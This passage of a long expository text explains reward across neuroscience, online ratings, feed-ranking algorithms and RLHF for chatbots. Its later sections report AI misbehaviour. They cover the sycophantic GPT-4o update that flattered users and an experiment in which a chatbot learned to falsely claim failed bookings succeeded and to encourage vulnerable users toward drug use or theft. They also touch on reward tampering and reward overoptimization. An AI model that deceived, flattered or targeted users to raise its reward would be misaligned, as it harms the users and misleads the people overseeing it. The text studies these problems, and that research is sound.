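Neuroscientists disagree about whether to revise the prediction-error theory in light of such findings or replace it. *Explaining dopamine through prediction errors and beyond* (Gershman, Assad and colleagues, 2024) calls the original version "probably too simple" but argues that the idea can be extended. *Dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens core signals perceived saliency* (Kutlu, Zachry and colleagues, 2021) argues that dopamine in one central part of the striatum tracks how much an event stands out, whether it is good or bad, and merely resembles a prediction error in some experiments with rewards.

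Much of the argument is about how much researchers can adjust a theory before it stops predicting anything. In 2013 researchers found that dopamine ramps up as a rat approaches a reward it fully expects, although on the standard account it should stay flat. With γ = 0.9, the correct values on the last steps before a reward of 10 are 7.29, 8.1, 9 and 10, and every error is zero (0.9 × 8.1 − 7.29 = 0, for example). But if the animal's estimates rise more steeply, such as from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8, the errors ramp up from 0.8 to 1.6 to 3.2. Dudhabhate and Costa regard this as a straightforward adjustment. Vijay Namboodiri, a neuroscientist at the University of California, San Francisco, told The Transmitter that the theory "could literally fit everything" with enough freedom to choose the inputs.

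Namboodiri and his colleagues have proposed that dopamine marks an event as worth explaining, so that the animal looks back for its cause. They tested this against the standard model in 11 experiments. In one, mice repeatedly got sugar at unpredictable moments. The standard model predicts that the dopamine response will shrink with repetition, but it grew. Joe Paton, director of the neuroscience programme at the Champalimaud Foundation in Lisbon, told The Transmitter that when his group ran the same tests, other prediction-error models could explain most of the data. Namboodiri accepts this but objects that an animal can't use a different algorithm for each paper. That objection seems fair, and it applies equally to the newer models with many signals, which have more adjustable parts.

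### What hunger does to reward

So far the reward r for a drop of juice has been fixed at 10, but food is worth a lot to an animal before a meal and little after it. In homeostatic accounts, named after the body's tendency to keep its internal conditions steady, the reward of a meal is how much closer it brings the animal to the state its body needs. In a simple version, the drive to eat is the square of the shortage, and the reward is the drop in drive. An animal that is 4 units short and eats 1 unit reduces its drive from 16 to 9, a reward of 7. If it is only 1 unit short, the same unit brings a reward of 1, and if it is already full, the reward is −1.

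This reward also discourages the animal from starving itself to enjoy the next meal. Going from 3 units short to 4 gives it a reward of −7, and eating its way back to 3 gives it +7, so without discounting it gains nothing from the cycle. Abel and Ho's runner closed the same loophole in her training.

One number is enough here, as long as the animal's state includes its hunger. The difficulty is in learning, because the value an animal learned for a lever while hungry is out of date as soon as it has eaten.

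Papageorgiou, Baudonnat and colleagues (2016), in *Mesolimbic Dopamine Encodes Prediction Errors in a State-Dependent Manner*, tested how quickly dopamine responses adjust when an animal's preferences change. Eight hungry rats learned that one lever gave food pellets and another gave sugar water, and on average they liked both equally. Before some sessions, they could have as much of one as they wanted for an hour, after which they preferred the other. On some trials, the researchers switched the rewards without warning. An unexpected pellet raised a rat's dopamine if it had filled up on sugar water, but not if it had filled up on pellets. When it had filled up on pellets, unexpected sugar water raised its dopamine instead.

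A cue announced each lever shortly before it came out, and the dopamine response to these cues adapted within the first fifth of the session. The first time each cue appeared, though, the response was lower for both, not just for the one whose reward the rat was tired of. The rats apparently had to taste the rewards again before the response to the cues fully reflected the new values, much as the formula would predict. But once the lever was out, dopamine was already lower for the unwanted reward than for the other, even before the rat had tasted either in that session. When the rats were hungry again in a later session, the old pattern was back from the first trial.

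Animals sometimes seem to change their preferences without tasting anything again. Millidge and colleagues cite an experiment in which rats learned that one lever meant sweet juice and another meant extremely unpleasant salt water. The experimenters then put the rats' bodies into a state like severe salt deficiency, which the rats had never experienced. The rats went straight to the salt lever. Ordinary temporal-difference learning can't explain this, because the salt lever's stored value would stay low until the rats had tasted the salt again and found it rewarding.

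Millidge and colleagues suggest that the brain stores a separate value for each kind of reward and weights each by the current need:

$$V=m_{\text{food}}V_{\text{food}}+m_{\text{water}}V_{\text{water}}$$

Suppose one lever has a food value of 6 and another has a water value of 5. A hungry animal might weight food at 1 and water at 0.2, which makes the levers worth 6 and 1. After a meal the weights change to 0.1 and 1, so the levers are worth 0.6 and 5, and the animal's preference reverses before it presses either one. The machine in the valley had the same advantage when it stored its scores for gold and water separately and combined them into one number only at the end. Other researchers explain such instant changes by planning, in which the animal works out where each action leads and judges the result by its present needs. Millidge and colleagues think planning is too complicated to be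 the full explanation, since even fruit flies, which have no cortex, adjust their behaviour to their needs.

In this model, many teaching signals feed into a single scale when the animal chooses. Whether the animal also has a single goal depends on where the weights come from. If the body sets them by a fixed rule that reflects its needs, the whole system may behave as if it were maximizing one number. Some evidence suggests that the rule isn't that simple. Millidge and colleagues mention that fish that first encountered a stimulus while hungry later chose it over an equally palatable alternative substantially more often than fish that first encountered it when full. A fish whose only goal was to eat well now would have no reason to prefer it.

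That doesn't refute the idea of a single goal, since, as Bowling and colleagues point out, an animal can have a coherent goal and pursue it badly. Dopamine recordings don't settle the question either. The Transmitter describes experiments in which Jesse Goldberg's laboratory at Cornell offered thirsty male songbirds water while a potential mate was answering their song. The birds' dopamine neurons stopped responding to water and responded to the female's call. These recordings fit either a switch from one goal to another or a single goal in which courtship briefly carried nearly all the weight.

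### The signal without the food

In 1954 the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner, at McGill University, let rats press a lever that sent a weak electric current into their brains. With the electrode in certain places, the rats pressed again and again, though the lever gave them no food, water or anything else they needed. Schultz recounts that the strength of this attraction led to the idea that the current was activating pleasure centres. Many of these places contain dopamine neurons or their branches. Experimenters have since used light to activate only dopamine neurons, and found that rodents and monkeys repeat whatever action triggers the light.

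A dopamine burst usually means that something has turned out better than expected. In these experiments, the current produces the burst when nothing has, so the animal gets the teaching signal without the benefit that normally comes with it. This is much like the gold added to Bre-X's sample bags, which raised the estimate without putting any gold in the hill. An artificial agent could reach the same position as the animal by tampering with its own reward.

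The formula suggests why this could be worse than an ordinary attraction. With a natural reward of 1, the error fades as the animal learns, and the value of the lever never rises above 1. But a drug or a current might force an error of at least 1 every time, whatever the animal expects. If the animal learns a fifth of each error, the value of the lever then rises by at least 0.2 with every press, without limit, and is at least 20 after a hundred presses. Dudhabhate and Costa note that some researchers have used unbounded errors like these to explain addiction, but that this explanation remains heavily disputed. Schultz reports that animals do learn to expect artificial stimulation, since their dopamine neurons pause when it fails to arrive, but this doesn't show whether the expectation ever stops growing.

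Repeated pressing also doesn't show that the rats enjoyed it. Kent Berridge, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, distinguishes wanting something from liking it and argues that dopamine mainly affects wanting. Rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine will starve beside a full dish unless someone feeds them. But they still lick their lips like healthy rats when sugar touches their tongues, which suggests that they like it. Berridge thinks dopamine makes a cue or an action attractive in the moment, while Schultz thinks it mainly teaches the animal what to expect. Both views can explain why a rat keeps returning to the lever. Berridge's view more easily explains the rats that ran to the salt, because they wanted the salt before they had ever enjoyed it.

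## What do stars, likes and clicks measure?

The monkeys in the juice auction could lose water or juice by bidding inaccurately. A hotel guest risks no such loss whether she gives two stars or five, and she can skip the rating altogether. Websites still use stars to rank hotels and workers, and likes and clicks to decide what people read. Developers train chatbots on similar judgements.

### From a stay to a score

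Suppose 60 of a hotel's 100 guests enjoyed their stay. If half of the happy guests leave a rating but only a quarter of the unhappy ones do, the website receives 30 good ratings and 10 bad ones. The hotel then appears to have pleased 75 percent of its guests instead of 60 percent. The 100 guests aren't a random sample of travelers either, since people tend to book places they expect to like.

Guests also use the scale differently. One gives five stars only to the best hotel she has ever stayed in, while another gives five whenever nothing goes wrong.

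Combining the ratings also involves judgements by the platform. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020) studies an online labour market where employers hire people for remote work such as programming and data entry. Employers score a worker on six aspects of the job. Skills and quality of work count for 20 percent each, and the other four, such as communication, for 15 percent each. The platform then weights each job's score by the job's dollar value. A worker with five stars on a $900 job and one star on a $100 job therefore averages 4.6, though the unweighted average is 3.

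Zervas, Proserpio and Byers explain in *A First Look at Online Reputation on Airbnb* that Airbnb, a website for renting homes and rooms, rounded a property's average rating to the nearest half-star and showed no rating until the property had three reviews. An average of 4.75 appeared as 5 stars, and an average of 4.74 as 4.5.

### Two hotels with four stars

Every guest at one hotel gives it four stars. Another hotel gets three five-star ratings for every one-star rating. Both average 4.0, since (5 + 5 + 5 + 1)/4 = 4, but few travellers would consider them equally good.

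Stars put experiences in order. A five-star stay was better than a four-star stay, at least for the same guest, but the stars don't tell us how much better. To take an average we need the sizes of the steps, and the usual average assumes that they are all equal. Filippas and colleagues assume less in their own analysis, where stars rise with satisfaction, apart from some random variation, but not necessarily in equal steps. Here are three scales that all keep the stars in the same order:

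| | Equal steps | Five barely better than four | Five much better than four |
|---|---|---|---|
| One star | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Four stars | 4 | 90 | 60 |
| Five stars | 5 | 100 | 100 |
| Average of the hotel with all fours | 4 | 90 | 60 |
| Average of the mixed hotel | 4 | 75 | 75 |

The hotels tie on the first scale, the steady one scores higher on the second, and the mixed one scores higher on the third. We could use von Neumann and Morgenstern's gambles to find out which scale is right for a given traveller. The equal-step average is right for someone who is indifferent between a certain four-star stay and a gamble with a 75 percent chance of a five-star stay and a 25 percent chance of a one-star stay. A couple on their honeymoon would probably refuse that gamble. But websites collect star ratings, not preferences among gambles, so their data don't show how large the steps between stars are.

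Some comparisons don't depend on the size of the steps between stars. If a third hotel gets half fours and half fives, it ranks above the hotel with all fours on any scale that keeps the stars in order. The all-fours hotel and the mixed hotel can't be ranked this way, because the first has more guests who gave at least four stars and the second has more who gave five. An algorithm rewarded with the average rating would still rank them, and would choose the mixed hotel if it had more than three fives for every one-star rating.

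### The first vote

People often see what others thought of something before they rate it. A comment with many up-votes may keep getting more because it is good or because readers are following the crowd. *Social influence bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) reported an experiment that could distinguish these explanations. On a news site similar to Reddit, the researchers gave some randomly chosen comments a first up-vote, gave others a first down-vote, and left the rest alone. Because the comments were assigned at random, quality couldn't explain any later difference between the groups.

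The experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months. MIT News reports that the next reader of a comment with an artificial up-vote was 32 percent more likely to vote it up, and that its final rating was 25 percent higher on average. Comments with an artificial down-vote attracted more down-votes, but also more up-votes from readers who seemed to be correcting an injustice, and the two effects cancelled out. The artificial up-vote made a difference in discussions of politics, business, and culture and society, but not in those of economics, IT or general news.

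At least part of the artificial vote's effect was a change of opinion, since the proportion of up-votes changed within groups of similar users. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, says that the vote also brought in more voters, but that the researchers found little evidence that these were a different type of person.

Users don't seem to correct unfair down-votes everywhere. In two similar experiments, *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016) found that a random up-vote raised the final rating of posts by 11 percent but had no reliable effect on comments. A random down-vote lowered the final rating of posts by about 5 percent and that of comments by 37 percent. Both papers found that an arbitrary early vote can have lasting effects, but their results differ on which votes last, so a platform can't remove the bias with one standard correction.

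### How a four became a bad rating

In the labour market that Filippas and colleagues studied, the average rating rose from 3.74 at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, and the share of jobs with a perfect score rose from 33 to 85 percent. Better work could have explained the increase, so the researchers looked for other signs of how satisfied employers were.

For a time the platform also asked employers whether they would hire the same worker again, and promised not to show the answer to workers or other employers. Of those who answered "definitely not", 28.4 percent publicly gave the worker four stars or more. Hardly anyone gave a favorable private answer and a low public rating. Over the following months private scores fell, while public scores for the same jobs rose slightly.

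Filippas and colleagues also trained a program on early written reviews to predict the stars from the words, then applied it to later ones. The words became more favourable, but the stars rose far more, and the researchers estimate that over half of the increase in stars was inflation. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 stars in 2015.

Employers might have been afraid of angry workers, or they might not have wanted to hurt anyone's career. A policy change helped separate the two motives. After ten months, the platform began publishing averages of the private scores, grouped so that workers usually couldn't tell who had given which score. Retaliation was still difficult, but a low score could now hurt a worker's chances of getting jobs. The private scores began to rise at once, while the tone of the written reviews changed little. This suggests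 that employers were acting more out of kindness than fear.

Kindness would be enough to make ratings high, but they keep rising because the harm a given rating does depends on the average. Four stars help a worker find the next job when the average is 3.74 but hurt the worker's chances when it is 4.85, so a considerate employer then gives five, which raises the average further. Filippas and colleagues found rising scores in all four of the other marketplaces for which they could get data.

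Inflation makes it harder to tell excellent workers from merely good ones, because ratings can't rise above five stars and the good workers catch up. If every rating rose by the same amount, the workers would stay in the same order and inflation would do little damage. Inflation also distorts lifetime averages, which count a four the same whether it was given when fours were praise or after they had become complaints.

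### Where every stay is above average

High ratings aren't proof of inflation, though. Zervas and colleagues collected the ratings of about 200,000 Airbnb properties in 2015 and about a million in 2018. The share with 4.5 or 5 stars fell from 94 percent to 91 percent. On the travel site TripAdvisor, only 26 percent of hotels had ratings that high in 2015, and the average was 3.8 stars, compared with 4.7 on Airbnb.

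The gap mostly disappears when we compare similar places. In 2015, 84 percent of the holiday rentals on TripAdvisor had at least 4.5 stars. People may enjoy rented homes more than hotels, or they may be more tactful about a person's home than about a company. Zervas and colleagues also matched about two thousand Airbnb listings with the same properties on TripAdvisor. Top ratings were still more common on Airbnb, and a property's ratings on the two sites were only weakly correlated. I find the weak correlation more worrying than the high averages, since two good measures of the same flat should roughly agree. Half-star rounding may partly explain it, because there is little variation to compare when nearly every property has 4.5 or 5 stars.

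Airbnb's *Our commitment to providing the highest quality stays* reports an average listing rating above 4.75, with five stars in more than four out of five reviews. It also reports that the company has removed over 400,000 listings that failed its standards since 2023. Removing bad listings raises the average by improving the actual quality of the stays on offer. But a platform may also benefit from a vague scale. *What's in an Airbnb Five-Star Rating?* argues that giving every adequate property the top rating makes customers willing to consider more of them, which increases Airbnb's profits. In 2019, over 71 percent of Airbnb's American listings displayed five stars.

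### Clicks as ratings

Social media platforms can't wait for stars. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* puts the output of Twitter, now called X, at about 400 million new posts a day, of which a user reads a few hundred. A recommender system removes clearly illegal posts, selects some candidates for each user and ranks them. The platform wants to keep people entertained so that they see more advertisements, but that goal is too broad to determine which post should come next. The system therefore predicts what the user will do with each post and adds up the predictions. A simple version is

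$$\text{score}=w_c\,P(\text{click})+w_r\,P(\text{reply})+w_t\,E(\text{minutes watched})$$

where P is a probability, E is an expected amount and the w's are weights that the platform chooses. Suppose a click has a weight of 1 and a minute of watching 0.2, and the system is comparing two videos:

| | Recipe | Political quarrel |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a click | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Chance of a reply | 0.01 | 0.05 |
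| Expected minutes | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Score if a reply has a weight of 1 | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| Score if a reply has a weight of 10 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

The order changes when the weight of a reply passes 5. The score is a weighted sum, like the one for gold and water in the valley, but its parts are signs of what the user wants, and the user may not want those signs for their own sake. Even if the system doesn't use reinforcement learning, the score acts as a reward because the system selects whatever raises it. Platforms then run experiments on users to see which ranking brings them back.

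A computer can count clicks exactly, but the count doesn't show why people clicked. A reply may be a thank-you or an insult. *Paper Skygest* (2026), a study of a feed of academic papers on the social network Bluesky, found that the rate of likes and reposts also depended strongly on how high a post had appeared. A good ranking should produce some of this effect, since it puts the best posts at the top. But if people also like posts because they see them first, the likes partly measure the system's own earlier ranking decisions, much as the votes on the news site were partly a response to a random vote.

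### What people say they want

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared people's behaviour with their own judgement. The researchers recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023 and used a browser extension to collect the first ten posts that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person. They also collected the ten latest posts from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all the posts in random order and said, among other things, whether they wanted to see posts like each one.

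Users liked Twitter's selection only slightly more than the latest posts, by 0.06 standard deviations (a standard deviation is a typical amount of variation between posts). They liked the political posts it selected less, by 0.18, and those posts were also much angrier, by 0.75. Yet Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed, so time spent was a poor guide to which political posts they wanted.

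Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the ten posts that each person most wanted to see. It was less angry and hostile, but almost all of the drop in hostility came from fewer attacks on the person's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The experiment had only about twenty posts per person to choose from, half of them picked by Twitter's ranking, so there may have been few civil posts from political opponents among them.

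*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the feeds of 715 American users with the values those users said they held, such as tradition or caring for others. A language model labelled the values in each post. Users' rankings of values had an average correlation of 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relation. The correlation with the values that X's algorithm promoted was −0.15.

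Replies may explain the difference. Likes and reposts fitted people's values, but replies fitted them much less, and among Democrats replies went slightly against those values, perhaps because people reply to argue. According to Epstein and colleagues, X weights a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like, so a user who argues with a post could get more posts of the same kind to argue with. The evidence for this loop is thin because it comes from 961 recorded actions by 149 people, few of which were replies. Epstein and colleagues call for an experiment to test it.

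*Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) built feeds from interviews about what participants wanted to see. Participants approved of 56 percent of the posts in these feeds and disapproved of 22 percent, compared with 50 and 28 percent in a baseline feed. Feeds built from a structured specification that participants filled in by hand were not reliably better than the baseline.

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults arranged news feeds themselves. Their feeds resembled the one that maximized engagement even less than randomly ordered feeds did. If clicks were only a noisy sign of what these people wanted, their choices should have matched the engagement feed better than chance. The participants also kept a similar amount of news from across the political divide, unlike in Milli and colleagues' experiment, though many of those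 interviewed were political independents.

### Why platforms keep counting clicks

Engagement data has the great advantage of being plentiful. Someone who scrolls past 300 posts reveals something about each one, but would soon close an app that asked 300 questions. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that survey answers and clicks on "show less" buttons are much rarer than engagement, and therefore harder to predict and optimize.

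Survey answers also have biases. People may say what they think a researcher wants to hear, or ask for documentaries and then watch football. For such reasons, economists have traditionally trusted people's choices more than their statements. What people want on reflection also isn't always good for others, as the one-sided feeds in Milli and colleagues' experiment suggest.

Most critics therefore want platforms to use both engagement and survey answers. Milli and colleagues describe a workshop with 18 experts on seven large platforms. The experts agreed that many platforms already predict how users would answer surveys and use these predictions in their rankings, and that this can bring users back more often. But engagement still dominates. A platform that earns its money from advertising has little reason to use answers that would shorten people's visits, although one experiment found that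 moving hostile posts down the feed didn't reduce likes and shares.

### One reward for many people

The machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert raises an objection that better questions wouldn't answer. In Interconnects' *Reward is not enough*, he points out that the reward hypothesis is usually about one agent with its own goal. On a platform, the agent is the recommender, and its environment is all the users together. The recommender's reward adds up what they do, so it has to trade off one user against another.

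Suppose Ann clicks 100 times a day and Ben 10 times. A new ranking rule raises Ann's clicks by 10 percent and halves Ben's. The total rises by 5, so the change looks like an improvement, though Ben may have lost the only part of the site he cared about. Personal feeds reduce the problem but don't remove it if Ann and Ben share a rule for weighting replies. Harsanyi's weighted sum also needs someone to choose the weights. Here the weights depend on how often people click, and Ann may click a lot because she is bored.

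Lambert asks whether a system that could read people's dopamine should favour those with the highest peaks. That would be a bad rule even for comparing pleasures, because it would favour people who are easily surprised over people used to good things.

This doesn't refute the reward hypothesis, because a platform can have a single goal, such as revenue. Lambert doesn't deny that suitable reward functions exist, but he doubts that we should look for them, and he objects to companies choosing the trade-offs for their users. He would let people state their own goals and have the algorithm follow them. One design he considers gives each person a separate system, so that no system has to trade Ann's clicks off against Ben's. Ann and Ben would still affect each other, for example when an angry reply from Ann appeared in Ben's feed.

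## What does a model learn from people's ratings?

A social platform ranks existing posts and can count people's reactions to them, but a chatbot writes a new answer each time, so nobody has rated it yet. Developers therefore train a second neural network, the reward model, to predict how people would judge an answer, and the chatbot learns from those predictions. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

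### From choices to rewards

RLHF starts with a language model, a program trained to continue text and usually then tuned on examples of good answers. The model writes two answers to the same question, and a rater picks the better one. This avoids one problem with star ratings, which is that a strict rater may give fewer stars than a generous one even when both prefer the same answer.

The developers then fit the reward model with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two answers, then

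$$P(A\text{ chosen over }B)=\frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}}$$

The formula's prediction depends only on the difference between the two rewards. If they are equal, it predicts that raters will choose A half the time. If A's reward is higher by 1, the prediction is 73 percent, and if it is higher by 3, 95 percent. Fitting estimates the difference from the raters' choices. If 80 of 100 raters chose A, the difference that makes their choices most likely is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. Because the network takes the question and the answer as input, it can also score answers that nobody has compared.

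In the last step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give the standard objective, which is to maximize

$$\text{average reward}-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{trained model}\,\|\,\text{original model})$$

The second term penalises the trained model for differing from the original. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 when both models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as the trained model gives more probability to answers that the original would rarely write. Raters mostly saw answers like the original model's, so the reward model is least reliable on answers unlike those.

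The number β sets how strongly drift from the original model is penalized. The ideal solution multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) approximates this solution in some of its tests. Suppose the original model gives answers A and B equally often and 60 percent of raters choose A, so that A's reward is higher by about 0.41. With β = 1, the trained model gives A 60 percent of the time, as often as the raters chose it. With a weaker penalty, β = 0.1, it gives A 98 percent of the time.

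### Sixty mild votes and forty strong ones

Suppose the 60 raters who chose A prefer it only slightly, by 1 unit of welfare, while the 40 who chose B prefer it by 10. The fitted difference is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 in A's favour. But giving everyone A instead of B lowers average welfare by 3.4 units (0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4). The reward would be the same if the 40 preferred B by 0.1 units or by 1,000, because each rater's choice counts once.

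This example assumes that raters always vote for the answer they prefer. If they instead make mistakes at the rate the Bradley–Terry formula predicts, raters who mildly prefer A choose it only 73 percent of the time, while those who strongly prefer B almost always choose B. A then gets about 44 percent of the votes, and the fitted difference is about −0.25, which correctly favours B. So mistakes can reveal something about how strongly raters feel, but only while preferences are weak. Someone who prefers B by 10 already chooses it more than 99.99 percent of the time, and caring ten times as much would hardly change that.

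*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) treats this as a case of hidden context, which is anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's data. Its example is a chatbot that helps American school students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for students with low incomes. Because the reward model combines the two groups' ratings without distinguishing them, the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. This slightly improves the answers for most users but badly hurts the students who need the money.

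Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from such comparisons, even with unlimited data, because different utilities can produce identical votes. If people reported their utilities as numbers, ordinary regression could recover the average. But this would remove the limit that one vote per comparison places on each person's influence. A small group with extreme preferences could then outweigh everyone else, which they warn could be dangerous, and anyone could gain influence by exaggerating.

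### What a third answer can change

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that with more than two answers, the reward model ranks them by a voting rule called the Borda count rather than simply following the majority. An answer's Borda count here is the average share of votes it gets against the others. The theorem assumes that raters compare all pairs equally often and that the reward model can give each answer any value.

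Add an answer C to the example. The 60 raters rank the answers A, B, C, and the 40 rank them B, C, A.

| | Share against the other two | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% against B, 60% against C | 60% |
| B | 40% against A, 100% against C | 70% |
| C | 40% against A, 0% against B | 20% |

Now B has the highest reward, about 0.3 above A, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B and nobody likes C best. The change helps the 40, who put A last, but a different third answer might not have helped them. The ranking of two answers therefore depends partly on which other answers the developers included.

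Raters can also exploit the rule. If the 60 pretend to like C better than B, B's average falls to 40 percent and C's rises to 50, so A wins again because its average is still 60. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this incentive to misreport is well known from elections and also exists in RLHF.

Preferences that run in a circle cause a different problem. Suppose a third of the raters rank the answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Each rater's ranking is consistent, but two thirds choose A over B, two thirds choose B over C, and two thirds choose C over A. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, odds of 2 to 1 for A over B and for B over C imply odds of 4 to 1 for A over C, but the actual odds are 1 to 2. No set of rewards can fit all three results, so the best fit gives every answer the same reward and predicts a tie for every pair, although the raters split 2 to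 1 on each.

One person's preferences can also form a circle. A rater might choose the shorter of two answers when they are about equally accurate, but the more accurate one when the gap in accuracy is large. If A is short and rough, C is long and precise, and B is in between, she may choose A over B and B over C, but C over A. As with the circle of tea, coffee and juice, there is no way to give each option a number so that the preferred one always has the higher number.

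### The GPT-4o update

Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are cheaper than paid comparisons, but giving them too much weight can make a model sycophantic, meaning that it tends to tell people what they want to hear. This happened with an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

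OpenAI first blamed GPT-4o's sycophancy on too much focus on "short-term feedback", in a statement reproduced in a post on its user forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). A news report, *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, summarizes the fuller diagnosis. OpenAI had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions as a reward signal, which weakened the influence of other reward models that had kept sycophancy in check.

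A modest change in the weights might be enough to cause this. Suppose the older reward models score a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. If the thumbs signal counts for 30 percent of the total, the frank answer still scores 0.1 higher overall. At 40 percent, it scores 0.2 lower.

Some of OpenAI's testers felt that the model was slightly off, but nobody had told them to look for sycophancy, and the company's other pre-release evaluations did not detect it. OpenAI released the model because users reacted well to it in A/B tests, which give different versions to different people. This was weak reassurance, because the new reward had also favoured responses that users immediately liked. The episode is good evidence that a developer can miss sycophancy in a product with hundreds of millions of users, but weaker evidence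 about the cause, since the explanation comes from OpenAI's own account of a live release rather than a controlled experiment.

### Training on users who can be fooled

Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested the cause more directly in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot from Meta, toward conversations that got a thumbs-up and away from those that got a thumbs-down. Other language models played the users and gave the ratings. The conversations covered personal problems, travel bookings, risky decisions and politics.

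The chatbot already had safety training and at first behaved well in nearly all of these conversations, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the booking conversations, the tool always failed, but the user couldn't see the error and tended to give a bad rating if the chatbot mentioned it, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through. When simulated users wanted encouragement to use drugs or steal, it learned to encourage them.

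At first all the simulated users rewarded such answers, which is unrealistic, so Williams and colleagues made most of the users with personal problems respond well to honest advice. Even when only 2 percent rewarded harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognize those users and encourage them, while it gave everyone else proper advice. The chatbot could read a description of each user, such as whether the person was gullible or independent, so it could earn more reward from those users without losing any from the rest. The targeting also appeared when the descriptions didn't call these users gullible.

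The obvious fixes worked only partly. Mixing in standard safety examples improved scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, but it made little difference to the personal conversations, even when the examples made up as much as 75 percent of the training data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the data often helped more. In the booking task, though, the chatbot stopped lying and began talking users out of the trip instead, for example by asking if they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. The standard tests often showed little or no change after the harmful training, and when 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the scores matched those of the original model.

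Williams and colleagues chose situations in which they expected trouble and wrote the instructions for the simulated users, so we can't use the experiment to estimate how often real people reward harmful answers. But it does show that a chatbot can learn to target such people even if they are uncommon. Paid raters are harder to target, because the chatbot usually has no information about who will judge its answer and has to find tricks that work on raters in general.

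In their 2026 survey, Wang and colleagues propose a broader hypothesis to explain sycophancy. People's values have many parts, but a reward model reduces them to one score. Agreement, politeness and length often go along with approval, so they raise the score, and a model can produce them more easily than it can improve its reasoning. When AI judges replace human raters, the chatbot can learn to cater to their biases in the same way. The hypothesis fits both the GPT-4o update and the simulated users, but it could also explain almost any failure of a reward model, so neither case is a strong test of it.

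### The gold standard that wasn't a person

Even without gullible users, a chatbot can learn to give answers that score well only because of errors in the reward model. To find out when this begins, researchers would have to ask people to judge a very large number of answers at every stage of training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this expense by using a large reward model in place of people. This "gold" reward model, named after the gold standard, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. Gao and colleagues used most of these to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They then optimized language models against the proxies and checked the results with the gold model.

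Besides reinforcement learning, they used a simpler method called best-of-n, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In both cases the gold score first rose and later fell, while the proxy score kept going up. If d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model, the gold scores followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(a-b\,d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(a-b\ln d)$$

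where a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. In the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = a/2b and is back where it started at d = a/b. For best-of-n, the divergence is about ln n − (n − 1)/n. With made-up values of a = 1 and b = 0.2, the curve looks like this:

| Answers to choose from | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
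| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| About 200 billion | 5.00 | 0 |

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then tested its predictions for 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimization than a smaller one but didn't exploit the proxy any more.

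Standard RLHF penalizes a model for drifting from the original. In these experiments, the penalty worked like stopping training early. It kept the model from going too far but didn't improve the gold score at any given distance from the original. This is the most awkward result for the method, though Gao and colleagues warn that it may depend on their training settings.

Aouad and colleagues report that later studies found a similar rise and fall in methods that learn directly from comparisons, without a separate reward model, and that combining several reward models reduces the problem. In their own 2026 experiment, they tested how much additional comparisons help, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score that best-of-n reached grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

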